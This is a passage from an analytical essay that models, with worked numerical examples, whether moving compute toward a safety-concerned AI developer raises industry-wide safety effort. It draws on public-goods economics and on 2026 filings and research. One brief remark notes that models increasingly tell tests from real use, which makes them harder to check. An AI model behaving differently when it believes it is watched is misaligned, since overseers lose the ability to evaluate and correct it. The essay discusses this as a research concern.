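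Each lab gains when the other's cost falls, so a concerned lab has a reason to publish its safety methods beyond any credit it gets for them. At the 30/70 split, halving both labs' costs doubles the total from 20 units to 40 without moving any compute. Moving five units of compute to A at that split, with equal costs, adds nothing. Someone with a fixed budget for improving AI safety might therefore do better to fund methods that every developer can use than to help one developer grow, though this depends on how many techniques transfer easily between companies' models.

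### Who is better at it?

Whether cost differences favour the shift depends on which developer is more productive at safety work, and either could plausibly be. A concerned lab can probably recruit people who want to do safety work, and it has more practice at it. If Amodei is right that many recruits choose Anthropic because of its responsible practices, some of them may do better work there than elsewhere. But an unconcerned lab may be larger, with more research engineers and better tools for running experiments. Anthropic argues that some safety research requires frontier models, which implies that a careful developer without them would be at a disadvantage.

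Average productivity can also be misleading. The theory depends on what each lab would achieve with a little more effort, which can't be inferred from its past achievements alone. A careless lab that has never tried some basic precautions could get a lot of safety from its first few units of effort, while a careful lab has already done the easy things.

Even then, diminishing returns make it hard to predict whether the total will rise or fall. Ley gives an example with two agents who have the same tastes. The first produces a public good equal to the square root of what it spends, and the second produces two units for every unit it spends. When the first agent's share of total wealth rises from 5 to 10 percent, the public good falls from about 0.96 to 0.93, even though the first agent's last bit of spending is still more than four times as productive as the second's. The first agent's returns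 drop so quickly that it puts nearly all its new wealth into private consumption. A small safety team with excellent ideas could be in the same position if it can't use much more compute.

When money moves rather than chips, the price of compute also matters. Anthropic rents much of its compute from larger companies, which presumably profit from it, so a dollar that moves to Anthropic from a company with its own data centres may buy less research, including safety research.

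All of this is hard to measure because safety research has no agreed unit of output. We can count papers, staff or chips, but these counts are poor measures of how much a developer has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. Companies' claims to be better at safety than their rivals deserve some suspicion. The most defensible guess is that safety-concerned developers are somewhat better at safety work on average, and that nobody knows which developers would make better use of additional resources.

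### Safety work that pays for itself

In the base example, labs care only about total safety effort. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, let charitable donors value both the total and their own gift, with warm glow, social pressure, guilt and sympathy as possible motives. Companies have rough equivalents, including a reputation with regulators, staff who joined to do safety research, and products that sell better when they are reliable. *The private provision of international impure public goods* uses the term *impure public good* for something that benefits everyone but also gives its provider a private benefit, and cites studies of NATO military spending as an example.

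Benefits like these weaken crowding out. If B tests its chatbot so that customers will trust it, a breakthrough at A gives B no reason to test less, because it doesn't make B's chatbot more trustworthy.

In the two-lab example, suppose a lab that works for its own benefit has the same weight on safety as before, but applies it to its own safety effort instead of the total. It then puts a fixed share of its compute into safety, half for A and a quarter for B, whatever the other lab does.

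| What A works for | What B works for | Total when A holds 30 | Total when A holds 35 | Change per unit moved to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The total | The total | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| The total | Its own benefit | 23.75 | 25.63 | +0.375 |
| Its own benefit | The total | 21.25 | 20.63 | −0.125 |
| Its own benefit | Its own benefit | 32.5 | 33.75 | +0.25 |

If A does safety work to raise the total and B does it for its own benefit, the shift raises total safety effort. If their motives are reversed, the shift lowers total effort, even though A still puts a larger share of its compute into safety than B does. As in Andreoni's 1989 result for donors, the direction depends on who is more altruistic. Predicting the effect of the shift therefore requires knowing why developers work on safety, as well as how much they spend on it.

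Total safety effort is highest when both labs do safety work for their own benefit, because then neither relies on the other to do it. But the commercial value of safety doesn't solve the whole problem, because customers pay for things that affect them. They want a model that follows instructions, gets facts right and doesn't leak their data. They have much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, or that won't undermine its operators' control years from now, because a catastrophe would hurt other companies' customers just as much.

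Product safety and catastrophic safety partly overlap. Better methods for making a model honest help with both, as Anthropic has argued. But a model that follows instructions more reliably also follows a malicious user's instructions more reliably, unless the developer does extra work to prevent it. Suppose that only a fifth of the work that labs do for their own benefit reduces catastrophic risk. If both labs work for their own benefit at the 30/70 split, they then provide 6.5 useful units rather than 32.5, and each unit of compute that moves to A adds only 0.05. Counting all of their safety spending would overestimate both the total and the effect of the shift fivefold.

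The same discount favors the shift when A aims its safety work at the total and only B's work is commercial. B then contributes 3.5 useful units at the 30/70 split, so the world loses little when B shrinks, and each unit that moves to A adds 0.475. The case for the shift is strongest when product safety makes up most of unconcerned developers' safety work but little of concerned developers'.

Some companies may also feel responsible for the risks they create. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads* (Kotchen, 2007) models people who give partly to make up for their own harm, for example by buying carbon offsets. In the model, average donations do not shrink to zero in a large economy. A developer with this motive would do safety work whatever its size, and would do more as its models became more dangerous. But if the extra safety work only offsets extra danger the developer has caused,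 its growth leaves everyone else about as safe as before.

### Which case do real developers resemble?

The base example doesn't easily explain why Anthropic was doing safety research when it was tiny compared with Google. If A holds 5 of the 100 units, it contributes only if its weight on safety is above about 0.83, far higher than 0.5. Perhaps the founders of a company devoted to safety did care that much, but there are other explanations, with different implications for the shift.

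The large labs may have been doing very little safety work. If B's weight is 0.05 instead of 0.25, a lab with A's preferences starts to contribute once it holds about 5 units of compute, or less than 2 if three equal labs with that low weight share the rest. With one such rival, total safety effort falls only from 5 units to 4.8 while A is small, and neutrality holds only while A has between 4.8 and 9.5 units. Beyond that, each unit of compute that moves to A adds half a unit of safety effort, and A needs only a tenth of the industry's compute to raise the total above the level without it. So if unconcerned developers put only a few percent of their compute into safety, most of the worrying results above apply only at sizes that a successful concerned developer would soon outgrow.

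A small lab that is unusually good at safety work would also start contributing earlier, because it gets more safety from the same resources. A lab whose staff want to do the research themselves would contribute at any size, whatever its rivals did. Safety researchers founded Anthropic, so this motive probably played some part there.

The behavior of unconcerned developers helps distinguish these explanations. If they valued safety work only for its contribution to the total, their low weight on safety would lead them to stop once a concerned rival grew moderately large. Yet 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, when Anthropic was already a major developer. A framework takes few resources compared with devoting a large share of a company's compute to safety, so these frameworks are weak evidence that the companies do much to reduce catastrophic risk. But they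 do suggest that many developers have private reasons to do some safety work, or at least to be seen doing it.

Reputation probably matters most to the company that sells itself as the careful one, so it is risky to assume that concerned developers do safety work to raise the total while unconcerned ones do it for their own benefit. If both labs in the example give these two motives equal weight, the shift still raises total safety effort, but by less than the 0.25 per unit it adds when both work only for their own benefit. Some of that effort may also be unrelated to catastrophe. The total could fall if the unconcerned developer were more altruistic than the concerned one, which is unlikely almost by definition, or if it were much better at safety work. The second condition could well be true of a large company with its own chips and a long research record, even if its leaders worry less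 about catastrophe than Anthropic's do.

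## Does the gain survive if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe?

The calculations so far have added up safety effort across developers, counting a unit at lab A the same as a unit at lab B. But if B releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, A's thorough testing of its own models doesn't prevent the harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that one careless developer could devastate the whole AI industry, with competitors bearing most of the losses. Whether the shift still helps depends on the *aggregation rule*, meaning how developers' separate efforts combine into one level of safety.

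### Four aggregation rules

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island, Anarchia, where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. In Brooks's retelling in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, the whole island floods once the sea tops the lowest dyke. One farmer's digging could replace another's on the farms behind a single levee, but no resident of Anarchia can make up for someone else's low dyke by raising their own.

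AI safety could follow any of these rules, depending on the danger:

- **Sum.** The level of safety is the total of all developers' efforts. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions works this way.
- **Weakest link.** The level is the smallest effort anyone makes. Caparrós and Finus, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, list curbing an epidemic and stopping money laundering among the examples.
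- **Best shot.** The level is the largest effort anyone makes, as with finding a cure for a disease.
- **Race winner only.** The level is the effort of whichever developer first builds a system powerful enough to settle what happens next. What the losers did no longer matters.

### The two labs under the weakest-link rule

Suppose again that labs A and B have 100 units of compute between them, but safety is now the smaller of their two efforts. Neither lab gains by doing more than the other, so each will match the other's effort, but only up to the level it would choose if safety depended on it alone. For a lab with compute w and weight a on safety, that level S satisfies a/S = (1 − a)/(w − S), which gives S = a · w. A's weight is 0.5 and B's is 0.25, so safety in the best equilibrium is the smaller of 0.5 × A's compute and 0.25 × B's.

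| A's compute | B's compute | Most A would do | Most B would do | Safety, weakest link | Expected safety, race winner only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| 30 | 70 | 15 | 17.5 | 15 | 16.8 |
| 33.3 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 33 |

When A grows from 30 units of compute to 80, safety doubles from 20 to 40 under the sum rule but falls from 15 to 5 under the weakest-link rule. A would be willing to do 40 units of safety work at that point, but 35 of them would be wasted. B still puts a quarter of its compute into safety, but it has only 20 units, so everyone's protection is limited to 5.

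Neither lab can rely on the other to do its safety work, so crowding out isn't the problem here. At the 30/70 split, each lab does 15 units of safety work, for a total of 30, compared with 20 under the sum rule. Premise 2, that other developers do not cut their safety effort in response, holds as long as they have enough compute to match the other lab's effort, but the shift takes away the compute that B would need to do so.

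The same logic gives a careful lab a reason to relax its safeguards. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) points out that OpenAI's policy on catastrophic risks has the company consider competitive dynamics as a reason to tolerate a greater number of dangerous deployments. This is much like the reasoning of a resident of Anarchia who sees that a neighbour's dyke is low and decides not to build a higher one.

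Even the figures in the table are optimistic. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) proves that if all players match one another, any level from zero up to the lowest one that any player prefers is an equilibrium. At the 30/70 split, both labs could stay at 3 units because neither would have a reason to move first. Hirshleifer expected people to settle on the best equilibrium, since everyone prefers it, but Cornes and Hartley note that experiments have not supported this.

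They also consider a slightly softer rule, under which a little more effort at one lab can make up for a little less at another. Identical contributors then have only one equilibrium, which is worse than the best one under the strict rule. Two labs with B's preferences and 50 units each could reach 12.5 under the strict rule, but would settle at about 7.1 under a rule only slightly softer. Four such labs would settle at about 3.8. When n labs make equal effort, a lab that adds one unit of effort raises safety by only about 1/n of a unit, so each lab does less.

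### Should the careful lab give compute away?

Caparrós and Finus report that neutrality fails under the weakest-link rule, citing work that includes Vicary (1990) and Cornes (1993). If people's preferences differ enough, a transfer that strengthens the weakest contributor raises safety and may leave everyone better off, including whoever paid for it.

Suppose lab A gives lab B 20 of its 80 units. Safety rises from 5 to 10, while A's other uses fall from 75 units to 50. A weighs the two equally, so it compares 75 × 5 = 375 with 50 × 10 = 500 and prefers to make the gift. This reverses the proposed shift, and it would be hard to recommend for AI because B would spend three quarters of the gift on other things, quite possibly on more dangerous models.

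A could raise safety much more by giving B safety work instead of compute. Caparrós and Finus observe that gifts in kind essentially turn a weakest-link problem into one where contributions add up. If A could work on B's systems as easily as on its own, at the 80/20 split it would spend 40 units, half on each lab's systems, and raise safety from 5 to 20. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a modest precedent, in which OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models in 2025. But a careless developer would have to give its competitor access and then fix the problems the competitor found.

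An agreement to raise the minimum standard faces a similar difficulty. In the model of Caparrós and Finus, when the parties are unequal and none compensates another, no stable agreement raises the standard above the level they would have reached without one, because the least interested party is already doing as much as it wants to.

### Best shot and race winner only

The shift looks better under the best-shot rule, where one developer's success is enough. Only one lab then does any safety work. At the 30/70 split there are two equilibria: A provides 15 units and B nothing, or B provides 17.5 and A nothing. Each lab would rather the other did the work. At 80/20 the only equilibrium is for A to provide 40. Cornes and Hartley show more generally that a transfer can determine who contributes and leave both sides better off.

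For the race-winner rule, the table assumes that each lab plans as if it will win and that its chance of winning equals its share of compute. Expected safety is lowest when A holds a third of the compute, which is also where the weakest-link level peaks. Beyond that point, giving A more compute raises expected safety, because A is the more careful lab and becomes more likely to win and better prepared. At the 80/20 split, expected safety is 33, but there is still a one-in-five chance that B wins with only 5 units of safety effort.

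### What if the careless developer leaves the frontier?

The weakest-link example assumes that B goes on building dangerous systems however little compute it has left. If building them instead takes at least 15 units, safety falls from 16.7 to 3.75 as A grows from 33.3 units to 85. When B loses one more unit, it can no longer build anything that could cause a catastrophe, so only A's effort counts and safety jumps to 43.

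A partial shift can therefore be worse than either no shift or a complete one. Starting from a 30/70 split, doing nothing leaves safety at 15, moving 50 units cuts it to 5, and moving 56 raises it to 43. This is a problem for advocates who expect only to weaken careless developers, but not for those who expect to push them out of the frontier altogether.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) gives some support to the idea that an exit helps. It models labs that share the risk of a catastrophe. Adding labs can lead each one to put a smaller share of its compute into capability research, but total risk still rises in the calibrated cases. The model holds safety effort fixed, so it can't show the dip before the exit.

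An exit may be hard to sustain. If several careless developers are at the frontier, all of them have to leave, and dividing the same compute among them makes the weakest link weaker. Splitting B's 70 units equally among three labs with its preferences lowers safety from 15 to 5.8. Developers also catch up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. A developer that drops out may therefore still reach today's dangerous capabilities fairly soon. The exit still gives the remaining developers some time, which is valuable if they use it to prepare defences.

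The dip may also be less steep than the table suggests. A lab with 20 units of compute probably builds less capable systems than a lab with 80, and may need less safety work to keep them under control. If safety depends on the share of compute spent on it, B is the weakest link at every split, because it spends only a quarter of its compute on safety, and the shift changes nothing until B leaves. Measuring by share would also remove an odd feature of the example, that A, the careful lab, is the weakest link whenever it holds less than a third of the compute.

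### Which rule fits which kind of safety work?

Published research comes closest to the sum rule, but it also partly follows the best-shot rule, since a second team that discovers the same technique adds little. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) distinguish the compute, funding and talent that go into safety research, which only one developer can use at a time, from the resulting knowledge, which everyone can use. But they also point out that some safety methods make models more capable, which gives developers and governments a reason to keep those methods private.

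Securing model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, fits the weakest-link rule closely. A thief needs only one copy and can take it from the worst-guarded developer whose model is good enough. If A triples its security budget, the thief can still steal from B. Strong security is expensive even for a small developer, so taking compute and money away from B could seriously weaken its security. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that companies are also tempted to free-ride on their competitors' security.

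A developer that tests its systems and monitors them after release protects only against its own failures. The effect on total risk resembles the weakest-link rule but is less severe. Suppose A has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and B, independently, a 20 percent chance. The overall risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. If A halves its risk, the total falls to 24 percent, and if B halves its risk instead, the total falls to 19 percent. Under the strict weakest-link rule, A's improvement would count for nothing, which undervalues the work of careful developers.

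Even an industry made up entirely of safety-concerned developers would be vulnerable to a mistake by any one of them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which the chance that someone does harm by mistake grows with the number of well-meaning but uncoordinated actors.

Defences outside the labs depend less on what the most careless developer does. Brooks objects that a nervous resident of Hirshleifer's island could build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland side. With two owners on a square island, this means walling three sides instead of two, which costs 50% more, but the neighbour's low dyke then no longer matters. Nobody can wall themselves off completely from an engineered pandemic, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends measures that work in a similar way, such as screening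 orders for synthetic DNA and patching critical software faster. A well-resourced careful developer could contribute a lot to these measures, whatever its rivals do. They are the shift's best chance of reducing the danger from a careless developer that stays at the frontier.

The race-winner rule applies mainly to work on controlling a particular system, and only if that system gives its developer a decisive lead. If several developers reach similar capabilities within months of each other, the precautions of those who weren't first probably matter too.

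### Do less concerned developers adopt published methods?

Discovering a safety method may depend on the combined effort of all developers. But publishing the method doesn't protect anyone from a developer that ignores it, so safety still depends on whether the least careful developer uses it.

Less concerned developers do sometimes adopt such methods. In 2022 Anthropic published constitutional AI, a technique in which a model judges answers against written principles and then learns from those judgements. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has said far less than Anthropic about catastrophic risk, but its 2024 technical paper on the V3 model reported using the constitutional AI approach, with the model's own votes as feedback. The paper also reported that this improved the model's results on subjective evaluations, so DeepSeek had a commercial reason to adopt the technique. The case is therefore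 poor evidence that DeepSeek would adopt a method that only made a catastrophe less likely.

Methods without such a payoff seem to spread less reliably. The Singapore Consensus concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives to use them. On child sexual abuse material, it describes the science as comparatively mature and lists adoption among the main remaining obstacles.

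In the two-lab example, much depends on whether B adopts A's safety methods. If A publishes methods that halve the compute B needs for safety work, and B uses them, then at the 80/20 split B's 5 units of safety compute produce twice as much safety, and the level rises from 5 to 10. A could achieve the same rise by giving B 20 units of compute, but that would also give B more compute for capability research. If B ignores the methods, the level stays at 5, however good A's research is.

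## What if the concerned developer spends its gain on capabilities?

If the supply of compute is fixed, using more of it for safety leaves less for everything else. In the two-lab example, moving ten units from B to A at the 40/60 split raises the labs' total safety effort from 20 to 25 units and lowers their other uses from 80 to 75. On these numbers, helping the concerned lab seems unlikely to speed up AI.

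But compute not spent on safety can go to serving customers as well as to capability research, and the split can change, as it did in the 1,000-unit example. The supply of compute also isn't fixed in practice. And a shift that lowers the industry's total capability research can still produce a stronger leading developer, whose systems may need more safety work than weaker ones would.

### Does the extra compute come from rivals?

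Suppose A holds 40 units of compute and B holds 60, and new investors give A 20 more. A still puts half its compute into safety and B puts in none, so total safety effort rises from 20 to 30. Compute for other uses also rises, from 80 to 90. If the 20 units had come from B, safety effort would have reached the same 30, but compute for other uses would have fallen to 70.

New compute can still make the world safer. The catastrophe probability in the 1,000-unit example, C / (C + 10S), depends only on the ratio of safety effort (S) to capability research (C). New compute therefore lowers the probability if its recipient uses it with a higher ratio of safety effort to capability research than the industry's current ratio. A easily meets this condition. If a lab divided new compute exactly as the industry already does, the probability would stay the same, but powerful systems would arrive sooner.

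Founding a safety-concerned lab mostly moves people between labs, since Anthropic's founders would otherwise have been working at OpenAI or somewhere similar. Funding one is more likely to bring new money into AI development. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed just before its shares began trading, describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $56 billion to $63 billion. The final offering was larger. Few of the buyers were choosing between Anthropic and a private stake in one of its rivals.

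Extra money doesn't necessarily become extra compute, though. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic still had $131 billion on hand in October 2026, most of what it had ever raised. A case study of Anthropic listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. If the limit is chips and electricity, a rich lab gets more compute by outbidding other buyers. The investment-research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of higher-cost short-term compute. Other buyers would presumably have used much of that capacity if Anthropic hadn't bought it.

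The compute that a safety-concerned developer gains may not come from another frontier developer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier labs together probably used less than half. When Anthropic outbids a bank or an online retailer for chips, frontier AI gets more compute even though the world's total stays the same.

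At least one frontier developer has clearly given up compute. SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, now rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Other rivals have kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, and reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI might have grown even faster without Anthropic bidding against it, so its growth doesn't rule out displacement.

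Over several years, displacement matters less because large orders lead suppliers to build more. Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres. Most of the compute behind Anthropic's growth is probably new to the frontier rather than diverted from rivals. If so, the two-lab example with 20 new units is a better guide than the one with a fixed total of 100.

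### The frontier depends on the leader

Adding up capability research across labs can also mislead, because two labs with 30 units each will run many of the same experiments. The most capable system in the world may therefore depend more on the largest research budget than on the total. Here is the fixed 100-unit example again, with all of a lab's other uses counted as capability research.

| A's compute | A's other uses | B's other uses | Total | Larger of the two |
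|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 66.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| 80 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The total falls with each row of the table. The larger lab's budget falls only until A holds two thirds of the compute, because until then the shift weakens the leader. After that A leads, and each further unit of compute it gains pushes the frontier forward by half a unit.

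Even with all 100 units of compute, A would have only 50 for uses other than safety, fewer than the 60 that B had at the start, because A puts half its compute into safety. A monopolist that put 10 percent into safety would have 90 units for other uses. To stay below 60, it would have to put more than 40 percent into safety, and no frontier developer is known to put in close to that much.

A concerned developer can lead on capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the company's own figures for its models' scores on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. If the trend is allowed to change after Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, the rate of progress rises from 15.7 points a year to 67.4. That estimate depends heavily on a single model. Even so, the scores read off the graph show a gain of about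 eight points in two months, when a gain of that size used to take around six.

The later evidence covers a longer period. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR also believed that much of the speed-up came from AI itself. Extra compute at a lab like this may therefore do more for capabilities than the same compute did in 2025.

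### Do the leader's advances reach its rivals?

So far we have assumed that each lab benefits only from its own capability research. If discoveries spread, A's research also makes B's systems stronger, so taking compute away from B slows it down less than it would if discoveries stayed private.

Suppose half of each lab's capability research also benefits the other. When A holds 40 units, B has 60 units of its own research and the equivalent of 10 more from A. When A holds 80, B has 20 of its own and 20 from A. B's own research has fallen by two thirds, but its effective research has fallen by only 43 percent. A careless lab with little compute may therefore still have fairly strong systems, and very little compute left to make them safe. This weakens one reassurance about the weakest-link rule, that such a lab will build weaker systems and so need less safety work.

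According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January 2026. This short lag doesn't prove that open-weight developers copy the leaders, since they might have made the same discoveries themselves. But a rival can learn a lot from a leader without seeing any code. It can hire the leader's staff, study its models' answers, or find out that something works, which tells the rival where to spend its own compute.

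Developers can limit, to some extent, how much their capability gains help other developers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This fits the company's older policy of generally not publishing its capability research. But a company with no interest in safety would make the same cuts to protect its lead, and they prevent outsiders from fully checking METR's conclusions about risk.

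### Do stronger systems need more safety work?

Growth in capabilities would matter much less if safety kept up automatically. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a simple way to express whether it does. A developer uses an amount of compute Xp to improve performance and an amount Xs to improve safety. Performance (p) and safety (s) are then:

p = g · Xp^β

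s = h · Xs^α · p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so s = 3 means a three-in-four chance of safety. The constants g and h measure how productive the developer is. The exponents α and β measure returns to compute. With an exponent of 0.5, four times the compute gives twice the result. The last exponent, θ, is the *safety-performance trade-off*, which measures how much harder systems are to make safe as they become more capable.

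Now let a developer grow without changing its priorities, so that both amounts of compute increase by a factor c.

1. Performance becomes g · (c · Xp)^β, which is c^β times what it was.
2. Because safety contains p^(−θ), the better performance multiplies s by c^(−θβ).
3. The extra safety compute multiplies s by c^α.
4. Overall, s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ).

So growth makes the developer safer if α is greater than θβ, and more dangerous if α is less than θβ. When α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1. The table shows what happens when a developer doubles both kinds of compute, and how much safety compute it would need to stay equally safe if it doubled its performance compute.

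| θ | s multiplied by | Disaster risk, if it was 25% | Safety compute needed to stand still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 22% | 1.41 times as much |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 times as much |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 28% | 2.83 times as much |

At θ = 1.5, a concerned developer could double its safety effort, keep the same priorities and still become more likely to cause a disaster. To avoid this, it would have to put an increasing share of its compute into safety as it grew.

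The formula C / (C + 10S) is a special case in which α, β and θ all equal 1, so using it assumes that doubling the whole industry leaves the risk unchanged. Whether the shift in the 1,000-unit example lowers the risk depends on that assumption. The shift raised safety effort by 17 percent and capability research by 29 percent. If α and β are equal, and we treat the industry as one developer, this lowers the risk when θ is below about 0.61 and raises it otherwise.

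Nobody seems to have a good estimate of θ for catastrophic risks. Jensen and colleagues point out that it can be negative, as when customers refuse to buy a self-driving car that isn't safe. They also acknowledge that researchers know far less about how compute improves safety than about how it improves performance, though safety has followed a similar pattern on some benchmarks. For the risk of losing control of AI, θ is probably positive, because models are getting better at telling tests from real use, which makes them harder to check. Nobody knows whether θ is above or below 1, and it could well change as systems improve.

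### How developers divide their compute

The 1,000-unit example assumed that the concerned developer put three times as large a share into capability research as its rival did. Real developers differ less. The figures below come from Epoch AI and count safety research as part of research and development.

| Developer | Period | Share of compute for research and development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about 75% |
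| OpenAI | 2025 | about 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | about 60% |
| MiniMax | first three quarters of 2025 | 79% |
| Z.ai | first half of 2025 | 95% |

The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, come from documents they published when they listed their shares. The Anthropic figure is less reliable because it rests on press reports that the company spent $4.1 billion training models, and on a reported profit margin that implies it spent another $2.7 billion answering customers' requests.

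Anthropic's filing for its share offering allows a second estimate. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from the company's accounts that paying customers used at most 38 percent of its compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Compute and infrastructure expense for that half-year totaled $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), so at least 73 percent, or about $6.5 billion, went to other uses.

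Besides capability research, that remainder includes compute for free users, the company's internal use of its own models, and safety work, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* puts at about 6 percent of research compute in one week of July 2026. The 73 percent is not comparable to OpenAI's 50 percent, because Epoch AI counts the compute OpenAI uses to answer its around one billion users as serving users, whether or not they pay.

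The 2025 figures of 60 and 50 percent are easier to compare. Suppose 100,000 chips move from OpenAI to Anthropic, and each company keeps dividing its compute as before. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic 1.19 million. If Anthropic puts 6 percent of its research compute into safety and OpenAI 3 percent (a made-up number), the two companies' combined safety effort rises by about 3 percent and their capability research by 0.5 percent. The shift looks good unless θ is very high. But if OpenAI also puts 6 percent into safety, both totals rise by 0.6 percent, and the shift has no net effect at θ = 1 and does harm above it. On these numbers, the difference in the share of compute each company uses for research matters less than the difference in the share of that research devoted to safety.

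The calculation uses averages, and a company may treat its next 100,000 chips differently from those it has. Anthropic's next chips could easily go to customers, since it says that demand for compute has historically exceeded its supply. But the maximum share of compute that paying customers could have used fell from 38 to 27 percent while total spending grew rapidly, which suggests that much of the new compute went elsewhere. Gan quotes the company's description of itself as "first and foremost a research lab" and infers that it values extra research compute more than the revenue from selling it.

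Mowshowitz reads the filing more bluntly, as saying that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week Anthropic measured safety work, AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of its research compute, twice the share used for safety work. Anthropic adds that it would expect different measurements if developers coordinated on a slower pace, so the current split partly reflects competition.

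### Who should give up compute for safety?

A concerned developer can do more safety work without growing, by taking compute from its customers or from its capability research. Gan's paper compares these two options.

Gan models a single lab that starts with AI able to automate coding and ends, 18 months later, with AI that outperforms the best human experts. The lab's compute doubles every six months. At "full speed" it puts 50 percent into capability research, 5 percent into safety and 45 percent into serving customers. The danger is a permanent loss of human control, and its monthly hazard is:

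(state risk + step risk × pace of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

State risk builds up for as long as the lab has a system of a given capability. Step risk comes from each advance, however slowly the lab makes it. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and reduces both risks. Half of the learning that happens at full speed needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety, so doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

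Gan takes the central risk figure, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and also tries 25 percent. Both figures are judgements, so the model can be used to work out their consequences but not to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. In the model, a regulator looks for the safest way to divide the lab's compute. Customers can lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months, and no advance can arrive more than a year late.

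If customers supply all the extra compute, the lab can raise its safety share to about 15 percent throughout, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Doing the work early lowers it further, to 51 percent under the best such rule that Gan found, which starts with more than a third of all compute in safety and returns to 5 percent halfway to the final capability level. If the probability starts at 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. Early safety work helps protect against nearly all of the danger still to come, and customers give up little because the lab's compute and models are still modest.

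None of this delays capabilities or gives the lab more chips. Gan's equations imply that the lab would finish in 17 months rather than 18 if it instead received a fifth more compute for capability research. Someone with influence over a concerned developer might therefore do more good by changing how it divides its compute than by helping it get more.

Moving compute from capability research to safety also gives the lab more time to learn before each advance. At the allocation Gan examines, a unit of compute moved to safety reduces hazard by 25 percent more if it comes from research than if it comes from customers. But taking it from research delays better models. If the lab can give its research chips to customers once the research is finished, that handover is delayed too. Taking compute from customers sacrifices less if the handover can be immediate, and taking it from research sacrifices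 less if it can't.

This result depends on the starting split. If research takes more than 64 percent of compute, it is the better source of extra safety compute in either case, because losing one more unit hardly slows it. Gan argues that Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest research is above that threshold, since at least 73 percent of compute goes to something other than serving paying customers, and that extra safety compute should therefore come from capability research. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because free users and internal use could account for the difference between 64 and 73 percent.

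If safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, moving compute to safety from research reduces the modeled hazard less than moving it from customers, because slower research leaves the lab with dangerous systems for longer while it learns little. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the lab reaches the final capability level. In one variation where the danger continues, a fixed rule that puts about 15 percent of compute into safety still leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

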